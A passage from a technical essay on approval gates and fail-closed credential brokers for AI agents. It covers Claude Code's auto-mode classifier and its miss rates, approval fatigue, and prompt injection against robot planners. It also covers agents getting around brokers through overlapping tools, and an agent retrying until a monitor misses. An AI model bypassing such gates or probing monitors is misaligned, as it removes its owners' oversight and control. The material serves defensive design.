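where H is the hash function and *n* is a number that the system uses only once. Just before running the call, the gate computes the hash again from the call it is about to run. It goes ahead only if the signature matches that hash, the expiry time hasn't passed and *n* is unused. It must check *n* and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies of the call that arrive together could both pass.

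In the example, the new table name changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches and the gate refuses. Each part of the hash prevents a different misuse.

| Part of the hash | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Action and arguments | An approval for the test table deletes the live one |
| Requester | A different agent uses the approval |
| Expiry | An agent uses an approval from last month |
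| Single-use number | An agent repeats an approved payment |

CB4A does only some of this. The envelope that the agent signs has no field for arguments such as the text of a Slack message. Under the model Hartman recommends, the approval also covers every call the token allows until the token expires. If the broker makes the call itself, it can at least compare the call with the approval.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a design that ties each approval to one action. It adapts passkeys, which replace passwords with a private key that stays on the user's device. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware where the model can't reach them. A person first signs a mandate that lists the services and actions open to the agent, the actions that need fresh approval each time, and an expiry date. The authenticator signs routine calls under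 the mandate alone. A call that needs fresh approval takes four more steps:

1. The authenticator assembles a record of the call. It includes the action, the service's address, a one-time challenge from the service, the mandate's hash and a counter that only increases.
2. It sends a summary of the action to the person's device.
3. The person approves with a passkey, which signs the hash of the record.
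4. The service checks the signature, the challenge, the counter and the mandate, and refuses the call if any of them is wrong.

The program that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't substitute another one. If the table name changed after step 3, the service would reject the request, which is safer than relying on a check inside the agent's software.

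Ganesan's design has some weaknesses. After a successful check, the service issues a short-lived token, so the approval limits the agent to one action only if the token is limited to that action. The description of the action also has to be precise. If it reads "delete records" without naming the table, the table can change without altering the hash. The person approving the call sees a summary, so they depend on the authenticator to describe the call accurately. Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the system, and the security analysis is informal.

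Claude Code has a limited check of this kind. It can deny a call if a hook changes the call's arguments after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it always will.

### Approving without reading

A signed approval proves that the owner approved this exact deletion, but not that the owner read the table's name. People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

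Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but gives no sample size or period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97 per cent. Neither figure proves much by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful reader might approve just as many. Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but they can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they think it is dangerous.

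Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's August article. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose company could lose its database.

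Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or turned off Claude Code's prompts for shell commands.

Hartman proposes four countermeasures:

- a limit on how many approval requests an agent can make in a given period
- an alert when the pattern of requests changes
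- a compulsory pause after a set number of approvals in a row
- occasional test requests, which are harmless but look suspicious, to check that the approver is paying attention

Anthropic's experiment gives some support to the limit and the pause, since testers did worse as the prompts accumulated. But even early in a session they approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts would probably help only a little. The pause also conflicts with the timeout. If approvals stop for ten minutes, a request that arrives at the start expires before anyone can answer it, which is safe but stops the work.

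Test requests could reveal which approvers aren't reading what they approve, though Hartman doesn't specify what should happen to someone who fails. He concedes that technical controls can't fully solve the problem. Ganesan doesn't settle whether people would read the authenticator's prompts carefully, leaving that question to future user studies.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The other response is to have a model do most of the reviewing. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews Claude's actions before they run, and the user sees few prompts.

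Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans, API keys and outside cloud providers. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and provider, unless an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, or somebody has chosen another mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for Pro, Max and Team users in most of its apps the following week.

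Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows reading and most edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. When it enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

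The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive Claude's commentary, so the agent can't use it to argue for a request. It also doesn't receive tool results, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. But with this limited view, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

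Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first flagged.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
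| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic ran these tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

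In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. This is the same problem as the changed table name, except that the approval is now a loosely worded sentence. Under Anthropic's current, stricter rule, the user has to name the branch to clear a blocked force-push, and the approval covers one action unless the user says it also covers later ones. A model still has to judge whether the user's words satisfy the rule.

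Prohibitions can get lost too. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but it doesn't store a rule. It rereads the conversation for each check, and Claude Code may remove the user's message when it condenses a long conversation, which also removes the prohibition. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

### When the classifier doesn't answer

Claude Code generally treats a missing verdict as a refusal. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Error reference* says that if the classifier is overloaded or returns a reply that Claude Code can't read, the action doesn't run and Claude can try again. Reads, searches and edits in the project folder continue because they don't need the classifier. If the conversation is too long for the classifier to process, Claude Code asks the user instead, or ends the run if it is unattended.

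In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of its normal exchange with Claude Code. If the server's reply breaks off, arrives garbled or takes too long, Claude Code denies the action, and it can stop Claude's turn after ten such replies in a row. If the server doesn't offer reviews for that session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier. This is a reasonable fallback because a model still has to approve the action.

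Claude Code pauses auto mode and prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. These thresholds are fixed.

The limit matters because an agent can keep trying variations until one gets through. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be about 43 per cent after three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and about 98 per cent after twenty. A classifier that blocks a command will probably also block close copies of it, so real attempts aren't independent and these figures likely overstate the risk.

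In auto mode, the decision goes to a person after three blocks in a row. People approve nearly every prompt they see, but they may pay more attention to this one because prompts are rare in this mode.

An unattended run usually has no person to ask. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode described ending the process when such a run reached the limit. According to its current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. Each refusal still fails closed, but the agent can keep trying after it reaches the limit. A developer who leaves agents running overnight may want to add a limit that prevents further attempts.

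### How auto mode compares with manual review

Anthropic also ran the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports the totals and the cases where the tester and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
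| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, because the person approved most commands.

A classifier that blocked everything would also have scored 100 per cent, so interpreting the result requires knowing how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Anthropic doesn't give that rate for this experiment. Its earlier test found a rate of 0.4 per cent, which suggests that the rate is low here too, but that test used different commands and an older model. The commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous, and auto mode may do worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

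Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the comparison leaves out all unflagged sessions.

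Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of those attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement probably didn't come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

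Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even with permission checks switched off, so this test can't show much about what auto mode's classifier adds.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests on a product it sells. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that it would probably remain even if the tests were fairly biased, but it applies to people who mostly weren't reading what they were asked to approve. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

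## Why failing closed is a baseline control, and what it costs

A gate that refuses on every error and every silence will sometimes stop legitimate work for hours. Hartman accepts that cost even in the smallest version of CB4A. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

- Checkers fail.
- An attacker, or the agent itself, can cause the failure.
- Agents act fast enough to do a lot of damage in a short outage.
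- Some harms can't be undone, while most delays can.

### How well the premises hold up

Checkers can fail. A tenth of the model's replies in PolicyGuard's final test were malformed, and a component that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A checker can also be running but lack the valid data it needs to decide. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots whose plans come from a language model. An operator signs a mission that lists what the robot may do, and the gate compares each proposed action with it. The gate refuses the action if the mission has expired, a field is missing, the information about the robot's state is out of date, or the checking code raises an error.

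An attacker could flood the checker with requests until it fails, and an agent could stop the checker's process. In Hartman's design for home users, every component runs on the same machine as the agents, so an agent with enough access could shut down the policy decision point or fill the disk that holds the log. Even without a hostile instruction, an agent asked to speed up a slow computer might end a process it didn't recognise. Running the components on separate machines from the agents makes this harder.

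If a gate fails open, attackers have a reason to break it, because doing so gets the forbidden call through. If it fails closed, breaking it only stops the work. Some attackers want that, so failing closed does make sabotage easier. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude denial-of-service attacks on the gate from their security proofs.

Agents' speed is a weaker reason to fail closed than it looks. An agent making five calls a second can make 300 in a minute, but many agents take several seconds to choose each step. A fast agent also loses more work when the broker refuses its requests. The worst harms, such as deleting a production database, need only one call. Speed matters most for small harms that add up, such as unwanted messages. It also matters because nobody is likely to notice a two-minute outage in time to step in.

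Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, argue that physical actions are especially hard to reverse, citing dropped objects and collisions. They built a control layer for robots with a dedicated recovery component, and 90.7 per cent of recoveries succeeded in simulation. Software can also do permanent harm, for example by leaking a password, which nobody can recall.

Some delays can't be undone, although assuming they can is reasonable for most office work. In Chepuri and Srivastava's main example, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a nurses' station before 14:30. If the gate is down until 14:35, the mission expires, the operator must sign a new one, and the medicine arrives late.

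### A rule for deciding

Whether to refuse during an outage depends on how likely a bad call is, how much harm it would do, and how much it costs to wait. Let

- *q* be the chance that a call made during the outage is one the working gate would have refused
- *H* be the harm that such a call would do
- *D* be the cost of delaying a good call.

If the gate lets the call run, the expected loss is *q* × *H*, because only a bad call does harm. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *D*, because only a good call loses anything by waiting. The gate should refuse when

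*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

which is the same as *q* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

The table applies the rule to three invented cases, all with a delay cost of $5.

| Case | *q* | *H* | Expected loss if the call runs | Expected loss if the gate refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 | $5 | Refuse |
| Minor harm | 0.001 | $10 | $0.01 | $5 | Allow |
| Minor harm, attacker in control | 0.9 | $10 | $9 | $0.50 | Refuse |

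If a bad call causes $50,000 of harm, refusing is better when more than about one call in 10,000 is bad, but if it causes $10 of harm, more than a third of calls must be bad for refusing to be better.

*D* usually grows as the outage goes on. If waiting costs $5 an hour, refusing the calls in the $50,000 case is better for about ten hours. After that, the organisation would do better to let them run or, preferably, to have a person do the work by hand.

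*H* is an average over everything the gate would have refused, including harmless calls refused by mistake. Those mistakes lower *H*, which can change whether failing closed is worthwhile. The baggage gate in the airline experiment was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. If a gate were wrong that often, and each correct refusal prevented a $50,000 loss, *H* would be about $2,400. The expected loss from letting a call run would then be about $2.40, less than the cost of the delay. The failure of an inaccurate gate is therefore a weak reason to stop work, though it would be better to fix the gate's rules.

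A working gate also lets some bad calls through. In simulation, Qin and colleagues' control layer stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. Refusing all calls during an outage only delays the bad ones that the gate would miss, because it will approve them once it's running again.

### Outages that somebody causes

The value of *q* depends on why the gate is down, so the minor-harm case is a weaker reason to fail open than it seems. An attacker who caused the outage probably already controls an agent and will use it mostly for calls the gate would have refused. The 0.9 in the table's last row is a guess for this situation.

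Chepuri and Srivastava put false instructions into the input to a robot's planning model, such as camera text or a voice transcript, and counted how often the model proposed an action outside the signed mission. Their experiments suggest how much an attacker can change an agent's behaviour just by planting text.

| Model | Fixed attack text | Attack text that a second model revised |
|---|---|---|
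| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 (18%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 (83%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

Qwen's rates are well above the one-third threshold for a $10 harm, and Claude's are below it. Both are small models, and Anthropic's latest models had far lower rates in the attack tests on Claude Code's auto mode. The trials also measured how easily an attacker can mislead a model, which matters less if the attacker has control before the outage starts.

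Most outages are presumably ordinary faults, and a broken gate usually can't tell an attack from a fault. Rare attacks can still noticeably affect the average, because *q* is a share of calls rather than of outages, and an attacker can make far more calls than a normal agent.

Suppose that every outage lasts an hour, in which an agent normally makes ten calls and an attacker makes 18,000 (five a second). If one outage in 100 is an attack, the average outage contains 180 bad calls and about ten good ones, so *q* is about 0.95. If each bad call does $10 of harm, refusing is better when more than about one outage in 3,600 is an attack. If the outside service limited each agent to ten calls an hour, that threshold would rise to about one in three.

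Failing open therefore seems defensible only for calls that do little harm, and only when something other than the gate limits how many of them an agent can make. The system must also sort calls by harm before an outage, because the component that normally sorts them may be the one that fails.

Failing open is even harder to justify for a credential broker. The agent normally holds no long-lived key, so to keep working without the broker, it would need access to a spare one. An attacker could steal that key at any time, not only while the broker is down.

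### Who treats it as a baseline

Hartman's minimum deployment, the lowest of his three feature levels, includes "fail-closed degradation for all critical components". Human approval comes only at the next level, so someone running one agent on a laptop would have a broker that fails closed before one that can request approval.

CB4A states its rule against failing open as "MUST NOT", in capitals, which in IETF documents marks an absolute requirement for anyone who implements the specification. But CB4A isn't a standard, so it doesn't oblige anyone to build a broker this way.

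The closest official text is probably *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the US standards agency. Two of these measures, which NIST calls controls, deal with failure.

SC-7(18), Fail Secure, requires organisations to prevent systems from entering an insecure state when a boundary protection device fails. NIST gives routers, firewalls and application gateways as examples of such devices. A broker that makes each call itself is much like an application gateway. A broker that issues a token and lets the agent call the service directly resembles one less, so an auditor might reasonably question whether the control covers it. NIST lists default deny as a separate control.

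SC-24, Fail in Known State, is more flexible. The organisation lists the failures it's concerned about and chooses the state the system should enter for each. That state doesn't have to be refusal. NIST's explanation mentions avoiding injury to people and damage to property, so a fire door that unlocks when the power fails could satisfy SC-24.

SC-24 also requires the system to preserve information about its state when it fails. For a broker, that would presumably include which tokens are live and which single-use approvals agents have already used. Chepuri and Srivastava note that if their gate restarts from an old copy of its records, a mission that the robot has already completed may become valid again. A broker could likewise refuse every request during an outage and then accept a used approval after restarting. They suggest storage that survives a crash, counters that only increase,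 or a trusted copy of the records on another machine.

These controls are baseline requirements only for some systems. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, marks Fail Secure "High", meaning that it belongs to the baseline for systems where a breach could do severe or catastrophic damage. Its page *SC-24 Fail in Known State* gives that control the same mark. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services, also applies Fail Secure to moderate-impact systems, according to *SC-7(18) Fail Secure (M)(H)*, the software vendor Cloudaware's copy of the requirements. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security includes Fail in Known State in its own catalogue.

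A control in the NIST catalogue binds a company only when a law, a contract or a scheme such as FedRAMP requires it. A cloud provider that wants FedRAMP authorisation for a moderate-impact service has to address Fail Secure, while a start-up with a few agents and no government customers can treat both controls as advice. NIST did not list either control among those it added or revised in its August 2025 update. Both are general rules for computer systems, so applying them to an agent's tool calls takes some interpretation.

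### The cost in hours

The most obvious objection is that a gate with many parts will often be unavailable. In CB4A, the broker refuses all new requests if the policy decision point, the credential delivery point, the vault or the audit trail is down. Hartman gives no availability figures, so suppose that each works 99.9 per cent of the time and that they fail independently. All four are then up 0.999⁴ of the time, or about 99.6 per cent. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected time spent refusing is

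8,760 × (1 − 0.999⁴) ≈ 35 hours.

The operator can reduce this downtime by duplicating components. With a second log store, the broker can continue as long as either store accepts the record. Both stores are down at the same time only one millionth of the time, so the other three components account for almost all of the remaining 26 hours.

| Arrangement | Expected refusal per year |
|---|---|
| One component | 8.8 hours |
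| Four required components | 35 hours |
| Four, with a second log store | 26 hours |
| All four duplicated | 2 minutes |
| All four duplicated, with a tenth of each one's downtime shared with its duplicate | 3.5 hours |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it. Two copies of a component often fail together because they run in the same data centre, received the same faulty update or depend on the same expired certificate. When there are no duplicates, assuming that components fail independently overstates the downtime. If all four components ran on one machine and always failed together, the broker would refuse requests for only 8.8 hours a year.

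Many users would also notice fewer than 35 hours. An agent that works only during a 40-hour week would run into about eight of them, while one that works day and night would run into all 35.

Suppose an agent makes ten requests an hour around the clock, and the outages delay 350 of them a year. At $5 per delay, failing closed costs about $1,750 a year. If the gate failed open instead, and one in 1,000 of those requests did $50,000 of harm, the expected loss would be $17,500 a year, with about a 30 per cent chance of at least one such loss. The second log store would prevent about 87 delays a year, saving roughly $435, so it is probably not worth buying for one agent but would be for a hundred.

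The arithmetic doesn't account for the delays all coming at once. When a shared broker stops, every agent in the company stops soon afterwards, including any used to repair the company's systems. An agent can't restart the broker if it needs a credential from the broker to do so. The people on call need access that doesn't depend on the broker.

### When doing nothing is harmful

Refusing is safe only if it's safe to leave things as they are. For example, a robot arm that is pressing on someone's hand will keep hurting them if it stays still.

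Chepuri and Srivastava deal with this by separating the mission from emergencies. Their gate fails closed for ordinary actions, but the operator can authorise a few emergency actions in advance:

- stopping
- releasing a dangerous force
- returning to a marked safe position
- calling for human help.

A separate policy sets narrow conditions for when the robot may take each of these actions. This is still failing closed, because somebody has explicitly approved the actions for the situation, and the robot gains no other permissions when the gate breaks. They also warn that the controller must never carry out the language model's raw proposal just because the gate has crashed.

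Even these four emergency actions can fail or cause harm. Stopping could leave a robot blocking a fire exit, and releasing its grip could drop whatever it's carrying. To return to a safe position, the robot has to know where it is, which it may not if the outage has affected its sensors. Calling for help is the least risky of the four, though it may need a working network. Checking the conditions for these actions also requires up-to-date information about the robot's state, and the ordinary gate refuses when that information is stale. Chepuri and Srivastava don't explain what happens to the emergency actions in that case.

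An attacker can also exploit emergency actions. One of the researchers' attacks uses a false emergency to make the robot stop, wait or return to base. They meant to allow a return to base only when the battery was low, but in an early test with Claude Haiku 4.5 they left that condition out of the mission's rules, so the gate accepted a return it should have refused. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate refused it.

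The planning models proposed 109 unauthorised actions in 240 attack trials, and the gate refused all 109. It also accepted all seven harmless actions in a separate test. These were software trials without a physical robot. The paper reports no test of the emergency actions, so that idea, though sensible, is unproven.

A gate that checks an action only before it starts also can't stop a movement already under way. An emergency stop can, but only if something monitors the action and triggers the stop when needed. Qin and colleagues simulated cases where conditions changed after an action had begun. Without monitoring during the action, the robot continued unsafely every time. Their monitoring reduced this to 22.2 per cent of cases.

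For software agents, the nearest equivalent is permission to undo a step. Suppose the agent deletes a website's old address record and then can't add the new one because the gate has failed. Before deleting anything, it could ask the broker for a second token that only allows it to restore the old record. That token would have to last longer than a typical outage, but it would do little harm if stolen. Reordering the steps is simpler where the service allows it. If the agent adds the new record before deleting the old one, a refusal in between leaves the site running.

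### Unofficial bypasses and break-glass

When a broker outage stops people's work, they will look for a way around the broker. An engineer with a deadline might paste a long-lived key into the agent's settings and forget to remove it. If the key stays there for a year, the agent has unchecked access for that whole time, even if the outage lasted only an hour.

This objection is serious because it means failing closed could make a system less secure overall. Hartman lists it as a threat called "Fail-Open Under Pressure" and rates it high. He describes it as organisational pressure that leads to undocumented bypasses, and concedes that the remaining risk is a matter of governance and compliance.

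His answer is to provide an official bypass. Break-glass, named after the glass over a fire alarm, is a controlled emergency procedure that overrides the normal gate. In CB4A it has four conditions:

- Two people must authorise it.
- The broker still records everything in the audit trail.
- The override ends automatically, after 30 minutes by default.
- The organisation must review the incident afterwards.

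Each condition makes the official bypass better than a pasted key, which needs only one person, may leave no record and doesn't expire. The bypass also gives the engineer something to ask for, which may be its main benefit. None of this will help if finding two authorised people takes longer than pasting the key. If only two people hold the authority and each is reachable half the time, both are reachable 25 per cent of the time. If five people hold it, at least two are reachable 81 per cent of the time, but an attacker who needs two people's keys then has five people to target instead of two.

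Break-glass can help for only about nine of the 35 hours, when the policy decision point is down, because that is the component it bypasses. It can't help when the vault or the credential delivery point is down, because the broker has no way to produce a token. It presumably can't help when the audit trail is down either, since it must still write to the log. The realistic options for these outages are duplicate components or a person who logs in to the service and does the work directly.

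Hartman also places break-glass one level above failing closed, so an operator who builds only the minimum gets the refusals but no approved way around them. That is probably tolerable at home, where one person owns the agent and the accounts and can post to Slack by hand. A home user couldn't meet the two-person rule in any case. The gap is a bigger problem for a small company, which has deadlines and colleagues but no approved procedure. It should at least write one down before the first outage.

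### Whether an override is itself failing open

Hartman's rule against failing open applies to the broker's default behaviour. Break-glass access requires a deliberate decision by two people, so it doesn't violate the rule as written, but it could still defeat the rule's purpose, depending on what they authorise.

Suppose two authorized people sign a statement that allows one agent to restart one server within the next 30 minutes. The broker then has a positive, authentic and current permission that covers the call. The permission came from people instead of the policy decision point, but the gate still fails closed because it refuses everything else.

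Suppose two people switch off the policy check for every agent for 30 minutes. The broker now issues tokens for whatever the agents request, and nobody approves the individual calls. The broker is failing open, even though two people chose this and the log records it. At five calls a second, a single agent could make 9,000 calls before the override ended.

The draft doesn't specify which kind it means, only that break-glass bypasses the policy decision point. The credential delivery point normally accepts only decisions signed by the policy decision point, so an implementer would have to add a second kind of signed instruction for emergencies. That route would always be available, so an attacker who obtained two people's keys could use it even when there was no emergency. The 30 minutes is only a default, and the draft sets no maximum.

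Chepuri and Srivastava's rules for high-risk robot actions suggest a narrower design. They require several supervisors to sign, and each approval is tied to one mission, one action and a summary of the robot's state, with an expiry time and a counter that prevents reuse. Permission to enter one restricted room therefore doesn't extend to the others. A broker could apply the same rules to break-glass requests and refuse any that doesn't name the agent, the service and the action.

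Even a narrow override depends on two people reading what they sign. About 86 per cent of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. If two people approved at that rate independently, both would approve about 75 per cent of the time. People handling a rare emergency may be more careful than testers clicking through routine prompts, or they may be more rushed. An attacker who can cause an outage can rush them, then send them a request to sign.

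## Keeping every call on the path through the broker

A broker that fails closed can block only the calls that reach it. If the standup agent has another way to post to Slack, the broker can't stop those posts. Complete mediation, the principle that rules out such side routes, dates from the 1970s, when engineers were trying to let many people share one computer safely.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

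Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, require a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed since. A short-lived token is such a result, so strictly speaking, only a broker that makes each call itself can check every access. But they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and wanted designers to review any departure carefully. A one-minute token seems easy to justify, much more so than a one-hour token.

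Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes a mechanism for doing this. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and some of them might be hostile. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

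- Nobody can tamper with it, since anyone who could alter it could switch off the protection.
- The system always invokes it. If some programs can skip it, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson gives a Honeywell computer as an example of failure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, and programs relied on the operating system for input and output, so it counted as part of the security mechanism. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too big to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

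If an agent has built-in tools that can act without going through the broker, the whole program that runs the agent becomes part of the security mechanism. That includes the language model that chooses the actions, which nobody can test completely.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that complete mediation had "failed to thrive", while least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs) had become a standard part of security work.

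### Another tool, key or network route

An agent generally needs three things to bypass the broker: a tool that can call the outside service, a network route to the service and a credential it accepts. Many agents have all three. Coding agents usually come with a shell, file access and a web tool, and a developer's laptop can reach most of the internet. The credential might be a key that an engineer pasted into a settings file during an outage.

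An agent can bypass the broker even when it isn't under attack. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent programs to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without going through the gateway. This isn't surprising, because the model had two tools for the same job and nothing forced it to use the gated one. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

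An attacker can bypass a broker that controls 19 of an agent's 20 tools by directing the agent to the twentieth, so covering 95 per cent of the tools doesn't stop 95 per cent of attacks. The agent may also turn to that tool without an attacker, since a model whose call fails will often look for another way to finish the task. The broker's log will show the calls it correctly refused but not the ones that bypassed it, so the owner could conclude that the control is working.

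An operator can check for routes that bypass the broker by stopping the broker, waiting for existing tokens to expire and then asking the agent to do something harmless on the service. If the task succeeds, the agent has another route. The operator should repeat the test with each of the agent's tools, because a single attempt covers only the tool the model chooses.

### Closing the other routes

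CB4A and aiAuthZ both include measures against bypass. Hartman takes his from cloud access security brokers, products that control how a company's staff use cloud services and that have had the same problem for over a decade.

aiAuthZ is a gateway that runs on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Each user signs every message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use number and the time, and by default the gateway rejects a message more than 300 seconds old. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message in its session. A web page that claims to speak for the owner therefore gains no authority from the claim.

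The gateway then checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable (file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of anything written) and whether the user has exceeded a rate limit. It adds each decision to a hash-chained log. By default, the gateway only returns its decision and the agent's own program makes the call, so a denial blocks the call only if that program enforces it. Operators can instead have the gateway forward the call itself.

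| Measure | What it takes from the agent | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Only the broker holds secrets | The credential | Local files, services that need no login, keys left elsewhere |
| Outbound network traffic can reach only the broker | The route | Actions on the agent's own machine |
| The operator removes overlapping built-in tools | The tool | Tools that nobody recognised as overlapping |
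| Software checks the configuration | Nothing, but it finds mistakes in the other measures | Unfamiliar agent programs, changes made after the check |

Hartman treats isolating the credentials as the most fundamental measure. The agent must have no network connection to the vault, no permission to read secrets and no access to files that store them. In aiAuthZ, the agent writes a named placeholder where the key would go, and the gateway substitutes the real key after authorising the call. Kodathala ranks this the strongest of aiAuthZ's three defences against bypass, because a tool that bypasses the gateway has no secret to use.

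That seems right for outside services, but deleting a file on the agent's own machine doesn't require a key. Moving a key into a vault also doesn't remove copies people made earlier, so an organisation introducing a broker should cancel its old keys and issue new ones that only the broker holds.

Hartman suggests three network measures: firewall rules that block direct traffic from agents to brokered services, intermediaries that check for a CB4A token before forwarding a request, and DNS settings that direct requests for a service to the broker. (DNS translates names such as slack.com into network addresses.) aiAuthZ is stricter. It runs the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and gives the agent no access to the host machine's files. This also deals with most of the local actions that credential isolation misses.

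Hartman's network rules conflict with the rest of his design. In the model he recommends, the agent takes a token and calls the service directly, but his firewall rule would block that call. The firewall and DNS measures suit a broker that makes the calls itself. Only the token-checking intermediaries fit the recommended model, and Hartman doesn't mention this in the draft.

The draft is also inconsistent about whether network enforcement is required. It is a "SHOULD" in the section on bypass and a "MUST" in the security considerations, and none of the three feature levels lists it. An operator who followed the minimum deployment list would build a broker that fails closed but might do nothing to stop agents from bypassing it. Hartman concedes that some environments, such as shared development machines without containers, can't enforce network rules. A home user's only computer may well be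 unable to enforce them either.

Even a locked-down network has to allow some traffic, and Hartman expects that sophisticated attempts to bypass the broker may get through. He therefore adds detection, including comparing the broker's records with the services' own logs and planting decoy credentials that raise an alarm when used. Detection can limit the damage, but only after the call has gone through.

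aiAuthZ includes a command-line program that reads the configuration files of common agent programs. It reports a failure if the gateway is listed alongside built-in shell, file or web tools that do the same jobs. Kodathala advises running it automatically with every software change, because an update or a new plug-in can restore a tool that somebody had removed. In a trial with the agent program OpenClaw, it passed a locked-down configuration and failed one with overlapping tools.

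An agent's actual behaviour may differ from what its configuration file specifies. The Cursor user whose three hooks never ran had configured them to fail closed, so a check of the settings would presumably have passed. Testing the agent with the broker stopped is slower than checking the settings but shows what the agent actually does, so it makes sense to do both.

### What aiAuthZ's experiments found

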